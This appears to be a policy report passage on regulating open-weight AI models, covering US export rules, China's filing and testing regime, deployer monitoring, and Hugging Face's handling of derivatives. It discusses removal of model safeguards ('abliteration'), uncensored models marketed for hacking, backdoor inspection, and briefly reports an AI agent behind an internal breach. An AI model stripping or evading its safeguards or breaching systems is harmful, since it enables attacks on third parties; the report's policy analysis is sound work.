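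An open-weight developer could not do that after publication. American export rules also generally exclude software and technology that are already public. Khawam argues that controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain. For an American model, the obvious point is before the developer publishes the weights. Export controls do little to keep Chinese models out of the United States, because they restrict what leaves the country. The Commerce Department has considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which Axios says would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Officials have also discussed making American companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches.

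A rule requiring permission before publication could also conflict with the First Amendment, because American courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people get approval before they speak. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing encryption software. An appeals panel sided with him in 1999, though the court later withdrew the opinion. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code can be protected speech.

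Weights are a harder case than source code because no person writes them. A developer could reply that researchers publish weights to share knowledge and that other researchers learn from studying them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unresolved and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system. In older film censorship cases, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and to prove that a film was unprotected, and it required prompt access to a court. A federal licensing system for weights with similar protections would be more likely to survive a challenge, but officials would have to justify each refusal in court, which would be difficult if the tests behind it were classified.

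## China's rules for public AI services built on open models

China requires official review of many AI services before launch, but publishing a model's weights does not appear to trigger it. The main rules are the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect that August. They place most duties on the "provider", meaning any organisation or person who uses generative AI to offer a service to the public, including through an API. A provider that downloaded its model has the same duties as one that trained its own.

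The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, but not research or internal use. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023) explains that regulators added this exclusion after public comments on a draft, and that it greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing a model.

The Measures do not mention open weights. A developer that only posts a file for download arguably provides no service, because the file generates nothing until somebody runs it. A developer that also offers its models through an API, as Z.ai does, is a provider for that service. Separate rules on "deep synthesis", China's legal term for AI-generated media and text, also cover companies that give providers technical support. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) states that these companies must also file their algorithms if they could influence public opinion.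 It is unclear whether offering a free download could count as technical support if the developer contributed nothing else.

### Before launch

A company in Guangzhou might download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on questions about renting a home, and want to offer it as a public chatbot. It must first make sure that its training data and base model have lawful sources. A model downloaded from the developer's own page under an MIT or Apache licence should usually pass. A re-uploaded copy that has lost its licence is riskier. The rule may therefore give companies a reason to respect licences even if no developer would sue them.

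The company must also carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define this phrase, but a public chatbot that discusses almost any topic probably qualifies.

A guide from the Guangzhou city government, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out two routes. A company that directly calls an already filed model, through an API or by other means, only has to register its application. Otherwise it must complete a full filing. The guide does not cover fine-tuned copies of filed models. The rental company should probably expect a full filing, since nobody has reviewed the new version.

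For a full filing, the company gets a form from the provincial cyberspace office and assesses its own service. It then submits the assessment report with its user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions. It also supplies test accounts with and without its added moderation, so reviewers can see how the model itself behaves. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the service. If it approves, the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), reviews the service and issues a filing number. A company that fails the national review has to restart the filing. Registration requires most of the same material but no security assessment report.

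The company must also file its algorithm, which is a separate procedure with a deadline of ten working days after the service starts.

Many companies have completed these steps. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 748 filed services and 435 registered applications between April 2024 and the end of 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reported another 48 services and 46 applications for January and February 2026. Digital Policy Alert recorded 72 and 49 more for March and April, bringing the total to 868 services and 530 applications in about two years. The figures do not include separate counts for open-weight models or failed applicants.

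### What the assessment tests

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is the national standard that supports filing and registration. It is formally a recommended standard, but a company that ignored it would struggle to pass the review. Model developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it.

The standard lists 31 risks, from inciting separatism to disclosing trade secrets. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must contain none of them. This test applies to the model's answers before any filtering, so a company cannot pass by putting a strict filter on an unsafe model. The rental company would therefore have to test its own fine-tuned version.

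For the assessment, the standard recommends a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, and a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. It also recommends two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model that refused every question about politics would do badly on it.

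Companies must also inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger. These inspections matter for anyone using a derivative model from an unknown developer. However, in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said China still lacked routine professional testing for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails.

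CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, questions how far regulators can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. A company must reassess its model internally after each important update, so it could have to repeat much of this work several times a year.

### While the chatbot runs

Once the chatbot is open to the public, the rental company is legally responsible for its output as a producer of online content, even though someone else trained the base model. The company must sign agreements with registered users, tell the public what the service is for, and provide a way to complain. Officials can require it to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

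Under the standard, the company also screens what users type and suspends those who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" material. It needs enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. The Measures limit this surveillance somewhat by barring providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or illegally keeping records that identify users. But providers must keep records when they act against a user for illegal activity.

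Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on AI-generated content, including text, and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. The rental company could meet the first requirement with a clear notice in the chat window. If it let users download a generated letter to a landlord, the file would need a hidden label identifying the provider.

The rules also forbid anyone to maliciously remove labels or supply tools to do so. This ban covers people who are not providers, but it does little about private copies of models that never add labels. Tse and colleagues warn that people can use such copies to mass-produce disinformation and phishing messages without any detectable signature.

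### After illegal output

If the chatbot starts telling tenants how to forge a landlord's signature, the company must promptly stop generating and transmitting the material, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report to the authorities. If a user is deliberately using the service for forgery, the company must warn the user or restrict or suspend their access, keep the records, and report the misuse as well. The Measures set no specific deadline for either report.

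Cybersecurity incidents have a much tighter reporting deadline. Under national rules in force since November 2025, the operator of an ordinary network service has four hours to report an incident that the rules class as relatively major or worse, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data. A bad answer from a chatbot would not normally count, but if attackers stole the chatbot's user records, the company might have to report the theft long before it knew whether the model had played any part.

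The Measures rely on other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, for most penalties. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 mention AI for the first time, mainly in a commitment to support research and strengthen risk monitoring. They also raise fines, which matters more to the rental company, to up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the gravest violations. Where no other law provides a penalty, officials can issue a warning or order the company to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

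The company doesn't have to tell the base model's developer, or other companies using the same model, about the fault. CAC is in a better position to warn them. Companies describe their models during filing, and the standard recommends that they publicly disclose which foundation model they use. If officials kept this information in a searchable form, they would need only minutes to find the other filed services built on a faulty model. There is no public evidence that officials use the filings this way, though it would be one of the most useful ways to use them.

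### Internal, private and foreign use

The same fine-tuned model can fall inside or outside the Measures depending on who uses it and where.

| Use of the model | Do the Measures apply? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot on a fine-tuned copy | Yes | Probably a full filing |
| Public chatbot that directly calls a filed model | Yes | Registration |
| Assistant for the company's own staff | No | No filing under the Measures; data and cybersecurity laws still apply |
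| Private person running a copy at home | No | No filing or monitoring |
| Chatbot hosted abroad but open to the public in mainland China | Yes | CAC can have other agencies block it |
| Copy that someone abroad runs for users there | No | Local law applies |

The rental company could therefore give the chatbot to its own staff without filing anything. If an employee used it to plan a fraud, ordinary criminal law would apply, but the Measures would not require the company to detect or report the misuse. The exemption would probably end if the company opened the chatbot to customers.

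For public services, the Chinese system avoids several of the problems in Europe and the United States. Unlike the EU AI Act, it requires even the operator of an ordinary customer-service chatbot to report illegal output. One identifiable company is responsible for the service and can switch it off. That responsibility doesn't depend on whether the company signed the developer's licence or how much computing power the last modifier used.

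But the people most likely to misuse an open model may never offer a public service. A criminal group that runs GLM-5.3 on rented machines has no reason to file, and the Measures don't help its victims find it. Someone outside China can remove the safeguards from a Chinese model and post the result without becoming a provider in China. CAC can have a foreign website blocked for users in mainland China, but this doesn't protect people elsewhere.

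The system also puts a considerable burden on small companies that only want to offer a harmless chatbot. Registration reduces this burden by letting them rely on someone else's filed model, but it may discourage them from adapting open models themselves. A small company might reasonably use a filed model through an API to avoid a full filing for its own fine-tuned copy, even if the copy would suit its customers better.

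### What TC260 asks of open-source developers

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, has focused more on what happens before anyone builds a service. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) noted growing concern about the abuse of open-source models in an earlier standards roadmap. In September 2026 the committee published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, prepared under CAC's guidance. The framework acknowledges that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards and that no one can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models as hard for outsiders to audit.

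According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 wants model developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules. Developers and communities would tell people who download a model about its risks and their security responsibilities, and would specify forbidden uses. Tse and colleagues' own framework for open-weight releases draws on TC260's work.

Many current releases would not meet this request, including GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released under a licence that forbids no uses, weeks before the framework was published. Even if a model's licence is permissive, honest users could learn what to avoid from a list of forbidden uses in the model card. Hosting platforms could make the request more effective by asking for the information at upload and repeating it on the pages of derivative models.

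The framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use it as a benchmark. TC260's recommendations can also become national standards. The committee published a technical document in February 2024 that developed into the national standard for AI services, which the government issued 14 months later. Open-source developers therefore have some reason to prepare for similar duties, even though no one can punish them for ignoring the framework today.

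### Safety duties and political control

Much of what Chinese regulators call AI safety is control of political speech. The Measures require providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. The same article covers terrorism, discrimination and violence, which many other governments try to limit. A report to the authorities could concern a user planning an attack or one criticising the government.

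The standard's recommended tests give political content considerable weight. Eight of the 31 risks are in its category on socialist values, and the assessment needs at least 50 questions on each. One of these eight risks combines threats to national security with harm to the national image. Endangering another person's physical or mental health needs only 20 questions. None of the 31 entries mentions hacking or biological weapons by name, although a model's help with either could come under broader entries such as national security. TC260's voluntary framework covers AI-assisted hacking much more directly.

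Other governments could adopt the useful parts of China's rules without the political ones. They could make the operator of a public chatbot responsible for it, require test accounts without filters, and make the operator report serious harm. They could limit these rules to specific dangers, such as fraud or weapons. A later government could add political speech to the list once companies had built the monitoring. An independent regulator and a right to appeal in court would reduce that risk, but companies would still be reading more of their users' conversations than many people would like.

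The political rules may also affect people outside China. Because the 90% test applies to a model's unfiltered answers, developers have a reason to train political limits into the weights. Some publish those same weights worldwide. A foreign company that downloads such a model should test how it answers questions about Chinese politics before using it in a school or a newsroom.

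## What companies that run open models can monitor

WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported in May that the companies that release open-weight models have "no idea how they're being used". The companies that run the models may know much more, which is why China's rules give them monitoring duties, as do the EU's for some uses.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the practical difficulties of this monitoring. It was written for the US standards agency NIST, which published it in March as NIST AI 800-4, and it draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with officials, companies and researchers. One workshop participant called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The workshop remarks are anonymous and come from notes, so they show what practitioners find hard but not how common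 each problem is.

### Four places to run the same model

| Where the model runs | What a company can log | Whose identity it can check | How it could notice abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud hardware | Machines, hours, payments, network traffic | The account holder, but not that customer's users | Complaints, unusual traffic, payment fraud |
| Another company's API | Accounts, payments, prompts and answers | Each account holder, though one account may serve many people | Filters, patterns across requests, review of stored prompts |
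| A business's own systems | Prompts, answers and the model's actions | Employees | Filters, security staff, reports from colleagues |
| A home computer | Nothing, because no company is involved | Nobody | Only through effects elsewhere, such as a scam message |

A cloud company does not normally look inside the machines it rents out. It cannot tell from billing records whether a chatbot is helping with homework or writing malware, because both use the same chips. The customer may also be a reseller with thousands of users whom the cloud company has never dealt with. But many people who want their own copy of a model as large as GLM-5.3 will have to rent machines, and if the police or a victim complain, the cloud company can find out who is paying and suspend the account. It could tell the model's developer very little, since it may not know which model was running.

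A company that sells API access can monitor the most, because a prompt normally has to reach its servers in readable form before the model can answer. It can filter prompts as they arrive, look for accounts that keep making dangerous requests, ask customers for identification and close accounts. How much it can reconstruct later depends on what it stores. Ambient, an API seller, may keep logins, billing records, timestamps and error codes, but not prompts or answers, according to its *Privacy & Data Handling*. Under its *Data Usage Policy*, Doubleword, another seller, applies zero retention only for customers who switch it on.

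Some requests pass through a router, a service that forwards them to one of several API sellers. Ambient warns that a router such as OpenRouter may keep its own logs. The seller may know only the router, not who sent the request, and the router and the seller may each assume that the other is checking for abuse.

A business that runs a model on its own machines can log what employees type and link it to their work accounts. It mostly has to worry about mistakes, such as wrong advice to a customer. Rao and colleagues found that such logs often have gaps, because the system runs across many machines or employees also use AI services through personal accounts. Maor (2026) warns in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organisations adopting open-weight models are not addressing the risks. A business that suspects a fault in the model itself can write to the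 developer if the model card gives a contact.

When someone misuses a model on a home computer, other people find out only when the results are shared, for instance when a fake nude appears on social media. The social network can remove the image and report it to the police without knowing which model made it, but the model's developer will probably never learn of the misuse.

### Passing on a warning

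A company that notices abuse still has to decide whom to tell. Participants in the NIST workshops did not know what deployers and developers should report to each other. They were also unsure whether a model's bad behaviour should be reported through the same channels as ordinary security flaws. Rao and colleagues cite research that points to the lack of a central body for reports about AI. A developer therefore learns how people use its model only if a deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from a customer, and chooses to tell the developer.

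Deployers have good reasons not to share information about misuse. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may forbid sharing. A report can also reveal trade secrets or expose the company to a lawsuit. If an API seller discovers that several accounts are using a modified model to write ransomware, it can close the accounts and go to the police. It could also describe the pattern to the developer without including any prompts, and the developer could pass that description on to other sellers. But unless a law or contract requires this, the seller does the work and takes the legal risk while its competitors get much of the benefit.

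### Tools that still work after release

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reviews which precautions remain useful once the weights are public. Developers sometimes publish filters alongside a model. Anyone can switch these off, but they help companies that want to prevent accidents, and they stop some unsophisticated users. People can also remove hidden watermarks and metadata from AI-generated content, but researchers still find them valuable for studying how such content spreads, presumably because many people leave them in.

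Methods for tracing a model's ancestry, including watermarks in its weights, are harder to switch off because they don't depend on separate software. The UK AI Security Institute compares them to fingerprints in a criminal investigation, which a careful person can avoid leaving but many people don't. It expects the main obstacle to be getting distribution platforms to adopt them. These methods can help identify a model, but not who is using it or for what.

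Staged release and customer identity checks let a developer monitor how approved users behave, but only until it publishes the weights. If serious misuse emerges later, the developer can stop offering downloads and publish a safer replacement, which may slow the spread of the original model. The institute's ratings of these methods are its researchers' best guesses.

### Partnership on AI's division of work

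In *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang set out what each kind of company could do to reduce the risks of open models. Their guidance for Partnership on AI followed a workshop with GitHub in April 2024. Ten of its 15 measures are meant to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it. The two detection measures are monitoring misuse and user feedback, and setting up channels for reporting incidents.

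The guidance explains the roles using the example of sexual images made without consent:

- Model providers, the original developers, can screen their training data and add filters.
- Model adapters, or modifiers, can add filters of their own.
- Hosting services can enforce rules against models tailored to make such images.
- Application developers can build in detection and a way for users to report abuse.

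Social networks can then limit the spread of images that get through. Srikumar and colleagues add that a hosting service that runs models for its visitors can monitor use much as an application developer can. Their description of the industry includes cloud companies, but their summary table of measures has no column for them. This leaves open what a cloud company should do when it learns that a customer is selling a dangerous service.

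Srikumar and colleagues also distinguish reckless use from deliberate misuse. Clear instructions and ready-made filters can help a careless company, but a criminal will ignore both, so policies against misuse also have to prepare the public and likely victims.

No public figures show how many companies have adopted the guidance. The UK AI Security Institute refers readers to it, so it has had some influence on official advice. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 matches one of the 15 measures, though there is no evidence that the guidance prompted it. Detection was still weak a year after the workshop. Participants told Rao and colleagues that many organisations were not monitoring for violations of their terms, even for people fine-tuning models to make child sexual abuse material.

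### What Abliteration could log

Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, modifies open models and sells API access to them. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, the company launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards on 31 August 2026. Z.ai had published the weights three days earlier. Abliteration advertises the service for offensive hacking and security tests that other models refuse. A spokesperson said its models would not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm.

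The company tells customers in *Zero Retention* (2026) that it stores the size and time of each request, error codes and billing details, but not prompts, answers or images. According to its *Trust Center* (2026), it also keeps account data while an account is active and billing records, typically for seven years. Neither page mentions checking customers' identities, although Stripe processes their payments. Both pages date from January, but the company's home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, still promised zero retention by default after the GLM-5.3 version went on sale.

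Suppose the police suspect that a particular customer used the service to write ransomware. If Abliteration keeps its promise, it could show when the customer sent requests and how long they were, but not what the customer asked. If the police had the ransomware but no suspect, they could not search past prompts for it. The company also could not use old prompts to warn intended victims or show Z.ai how people were misusing its model.

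Abliteration could keep its promise and still check identities, screen prompts in memory without storing them, and close the accounts of people who repeatedly ask for help with crimes. It must already have some way to block the few kinds of text it forbids, either in the model or in a separate filter. To publish the number of dangerous requests, the company would have to change its policy slightly, because it says it uses aggregate data only to improve reliability. Keeping flagged prompts or sending them to the police would require a much clearer exception to the promise.

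Abliteration sells a monitoring tool called Policy Gateway. Customers write their own rules, and the software allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates each request, then logs the decision in storage that the customer controls. A bank could use this to supervise its own security testers, but a criminal would leave the rules out and would control the logs.

### Who could require more

No US federal policy requires Abliteration to include specific safeguards, Gizmodo reported, and the government's voluntary review of new models excludes open ones. California's SB 53 applies to those who train frontier models. Z.ai's licence requires a security review only from very large companies. European or Chinese rules might apply if Abliteration served customers there. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities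 without regulation.

Abliteration's suppliers have more immediate power. The company says it runs on major cloud providers, and any of them, or Stripe, could require identity checks or abuse screening as a condition of service. Such requirements could be imposed quickly, but they would leave private companies to decide which lawful security tools their customers may sell. Abliteration could also look for a more permissive supplier or buy its own machines.

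Abliteration would find it easier to avoid pressure applied through the original developer. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, reported that on 23 October the company launched a second, cheaper service, which it described as its version of a DeepSeek model, and again promised zero retention. If Z.ai had somehow withdrawn GLM-5.3, Abliteration could still have sold the DeepSeek-based service.

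That launch came in the same week that researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites. Someone repairing a website and someone attacking it might both have asked a model how to exploit the flaws, and the company running the model could not reliably distinguish them by their stored prompts. Rao and colleagues note that even Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing how people use its own models, cannot definitively determine a user's intentions. Knowing that a customer is an established security firm would often be more informative than reading its prompts.

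### The case for keeping no logs

Customers have legitimate reasons to want zero retention. A hospital may need to keep patients' details private, and a security researcher may be describing a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. A store of such prompts would be a valuable target for thieves. Rao and colleagues add that removing names may not be enough to keep users anonymous, because the timestamps and activity details in an incident report can help an outsider identify the user.

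Many people choose open models to avoid trusting a supplier with this information. Monitoring duties for home users would require surveillance software on personal computers. Anyone with bad intentions could remove it or run the model on another machine, so the duties would fall mainly on honest people. The case for applying them to companies that sell access to strangers is much better, because these companies already process the prompts and profit from the use. Some criminals would then run their own copies, but the cost and skill required would deter casual ones.

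### Duties that depend on the danger

In July 2026 an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point proposed obligations that extend along the supply chain to inference providers, the companies that run models for others. It would make more sense to base the duty to screen for abuse on the danger of the service than on the size of the company, because a startup can sell access to a highly capable model with its safeguards removed. The company's size could determine how much paperwork it has to do.

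Companies could also report totals instead of user content. For example, an API seller might disclose that it handled 80 million requests in a month, flagged 12,000 as possible requests for help with cyberattacks and closed 40 accounts. Rao and colleagues describe existing tools that publish aggregate findings about how people use AI, and cite Clio's developers on the trade-off between privacy and detail. Totals could reveal a sudden rise in dangerous requests, but they could not identify a victim in time to help. Outsiders would also need to check the totals, since a company could flag fewer requests by using a weaker filter.

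A third proposal would limit identity checks to dangerous uses. The UK AI Security Institute includes customer checks among its precautions because they let a developer give access selectively. An API seller could let anyone use an ordinary model for coding or translation, but require verification before the model helps with exploits. This is harder with a model whose safeguards have been removed, because it no longer restricts dangerous help. The seller would have to filter requests before they reach the model or verify every customer. Criminals could still use stolen identities, and independent researchers without an employer to vouch for them would need another way to qualify.

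There is little evidence on what this monitoring would cost. Participants told Rao and colleagues that comprehensive monitoring is expensive, especially when people have to review the results or when an AI agent works on a long task, but they gave no figures. Some said companies may avoid monitoring because customers will not pay for it.

Much of the cost of monitoring would depend on the number of false alarms. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are serious attempts at crime. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 336 hours of work a day, and staff would read more than 100 requests from innocent people for each real attempt. The company could reduce the cost and the intrusion by reviewing only accounts with repeated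 alarms, but it would then miss people who ask once.

No published study compares misuse before and after an API seller introduced identity checks or abuse screening for an open model, so there is little evidence of how well these measures work. A regulator could first require them only of companies that sell the most dangerous services, and have those companies publish their costs, false alarms and confirmed cases of misuse for a year before extending the requirements to others.

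## Hugging Face and the removal of harmful derivatives

A hosting platform decides which models are easy to find, although it cannot see how people use them after downloading them. Hugging Face makes more of these decisions than anyone else. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 2.2 billion downloads, describes it as the main global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. According to NVIDIA, 18 million people use it to share more than 3 million models.

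NVIDIA agreed in 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. It promised to keep the site open to every developer's models and every company's chips, but did not mention content moderation in its announcement. *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (鲍) reports that NVIDIA expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says the US Justice Department has been asking whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI. The inquiry is about competition, but as the site's owner NVIDIA would also decide what to remove from it. NVIDIA could afford many more moderators than Hugging Face can. It also sells the chips that run open models, so it benefits when people use those models more.

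### What a platform can do

Hugging Face's mildest power is to require information from uploaders. It treats model cards as optional, but it could refuse any upload that lacked a licence, a model card or the name of the parent model. This would prevent accidental omissions, but dishonest uploaders could still provide false information.

Hugging Face also works with a company called Protect AI to scan models for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The scan protects people from downloads that attack their computers, but it does not test what a model will write, so a model that produces ransomware on request could pass.

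Hugging Face has a "Not For All Audiences" tag that puts a warning in front of pages with sexual or violent material. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023) lists four stronger responses to a model that users flag as high risk: showing it less prominently, asking the uploader to gate it, asking the uploader to make it private, or disabling access.

Gating requires visitors to accept terms and share their contact details before downloading a model. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, suggest that this may be little more than "friction theatre", because platforms do not verify the details. Hugging Face used a stricter version for Llama 2, which only people whose email addresses were on an approved list could download. Even weak gating gives the uploader a list of people to warn if the model turns out to be dangerous.

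The platform can also disable the demo on a model's page and the buttons that run the model on rented machines. This matters more for a model as large as GLM-5.3, which few people can run at home, than for a small image generator.

Hugging Face can remove a model or suspend the uploader's account. Before deleting anything, a platform could preserve a private copy of the weights and model card, the account records and a list of known derivatives. Investigators could then compare the model with one found at a crime scene. If the model makes child abuse images, keeping a copy may be illegal, so the platform would need to agree a procedure with the police beforehand.

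### The content policy and the report button

Hugging Face's current content policy dates from April 2025. The version recorded in *Hugging Face Content Policy* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, was still current in late October 2026. The policy prohibits any sexual content involving minors and sexual content made without consent. Uploaders must also take steps to minimise the risk that a model generates child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, although ConductAtlas labels this a rule for Australian users.

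Two of Hugging Face's clauses deal with hacking. One, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". The other bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate material outside its listed categories, which gives it the contractual power to remove almost any model it finds concerning.

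Anyone can report a model from a menu on its page. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the user chooses a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and writes a description, which opens a public discussion. Reports about comments go to the moderation team instead.

A public discussion lets the uploader respond and other users learn from the case. But publicly reporting that a model is unusually good at writing malware may advertise the model, and a woman who finds a model made to generate nude images of her would have to draw attention to it to complain. Private reports would be better in both cases, and Hugging Face could still publish its decision afterwards.

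### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to moderate than pictures because a model can contain forbidden content and also be used to make more. GPT-J, an early open language model, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. A model can also combine what it learned into something new, such as a real person's voice saying words they never spoke. A moderator can judge a picture by looking at it, but cannot find any of this by opening a model file. No set of test prompts can cover everything the model might produce.

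Gorwa and Veale write that a platform could judge a model's intended use, actual misuse or potential misuse. Intended use is usually the easiest to judge, because the uploader's title and description often reveal it. The platform needs evidence from outside its site to act on actual misuse. Judging potential misuse requires testing what the model can do and predicting how people will use it.

Hugging Face faced this problem in 2022, before it had a policy for such cases. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher, had trained a model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, and his chatbot then posted there more than 30,000 times. Hugging Face's chief executive at first offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added disclaimers and disabled the demo. Staff then blocked all access because they could find no licence or gate that would limit the model to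 research.

In 2023 Hugging Face removed models that imitated Xi Jinping singing, partly because a licence for the underlying software prohibited political use. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the platform still hosted models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden's voice. Gorwa and Veale doubt that a platform should enforce whatever terms an uploader writes. They would at least limit enforcement to an approved list of licences.

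### The removal in October 2026

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a derivative of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released that August. The uploader had removed the model's safeguards and marketed it for offensive hacking. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found similar models still on the site in November. The same uploader offered another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards, with gated access, and claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Someone else advertised a GLM-5.3 derivative for attacks and claimed that it had produced working ransomware in testing. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

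In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" and "uncensored", about 0.2% of its models. The count is close to Casper's 2025 estimate of 7,000, but the two may be based on different tags, so comparing them does not show whether the number is falling. The tags also do not show how capable a model is at hacking.

Ten people could review 6,500 models in about four months, spending an hour on each, though new uploads would add to the work. An hour is enough to read the model's card, try some standard requests and decide whether the model needs closer examination, but not to test it thoroughly. The number of models is therefore a poor reason to leave up those that their uploaders openly advertise for attacks.

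### Design, marketing or capability

The policy's wording does not settle which stripped models break it. The table shows how three possible tests would apply.

| Test | The model removed in October | A stripped model with a neutral description | The original GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing: does the uploader advertise it for attacks? | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| Design: did someone build or alter it to help attackers? | Probably remove | Unclear | Keep |
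| Capability: can it give attackers substantial help? | Remove | Remove if capable | Probably remove |

Marketing seems to explain the October removal best, but it does not explain why Hugging Face left up other models advertised for attacks. Perhaps it acted on a complaint about one model without looking for others. Judging models by their marketing is easy and stops uploaders from openly seeking criminal customers, but an uploader can get around it by posting the same weights under a milder name.

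The phrase "designed to" in the policy suggests judging a model by what it was designed to do. This test works for a model trained on examples of attacks against real companies. It works less well when someone has only removed a model's refusals, since the same change helps a novelist, a security tester and a thief.

A capability test addresses the danger most directly, but it would also flag the original model. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 developed working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate experiments, it complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its safeguards. Hugging Face could combine the tests by requiring verified access to highly capable models with their refusals removed, and deleting any also marketed for attacks.

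GitHub has dealt with a similar problem for longer. In 2021 it removed code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server software, although researchers often publish such code once a fix is available. Many security researchers objected, and GitHub adopted a narrower rule than it had first proposed. Its current acceptable use policy bans material that directly supports an active, unlawful attack and had no dual-use purpose before the attack. GitHub makes restrictions on dual-use material temporary where feasible, and project owners can appeal.

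Hugging Face could copy the appeals process, but the rule would be less useful there. GitHub can sometimes detect an attack because the attackers fetch files from its servers. A downloaded model can run without contacting Hugging Face again, so a platform that waited for evidence of an active attack would rarely find any.

### The case for hosting stripped models

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". He says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, worries about the free distribution of these models but accepts that they help professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

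When Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its systems, commercial models blocked some of the work, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported. The company managed with Z.ai's ordinary release of GLM-5.2. This is good evidence that defenders need models that will analyse malware, but much weaker evidence that they need models that refuse nothing.

Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told reporters that the benefits of models stripped of their limits do not outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make this kind of modification possible, is torn. He would like researchers to find ways to customise models without removing nearly all their limits.

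Verified access would preserve most of the benefit for security firms, but independent researchers would find it harder to qualify. The platform would have to check applicants itself or hire someone to do it, because an uploader who wants more downloads has little reason to turn people away.

### Nudification models

Nudification models make sexual images of real people from ordinary photographs. In June 2026, the publication Transformer found such tools on Hugging Face targeting a former member of Trump's cabinet and other senior American political figures. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. Hugging Face removed some, but not all, of the models that Transformer reported. In July, *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*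 (Moon, 2026) covered an investigation which found that most of the models researchers examined would make deepfakes without the subject's consent.

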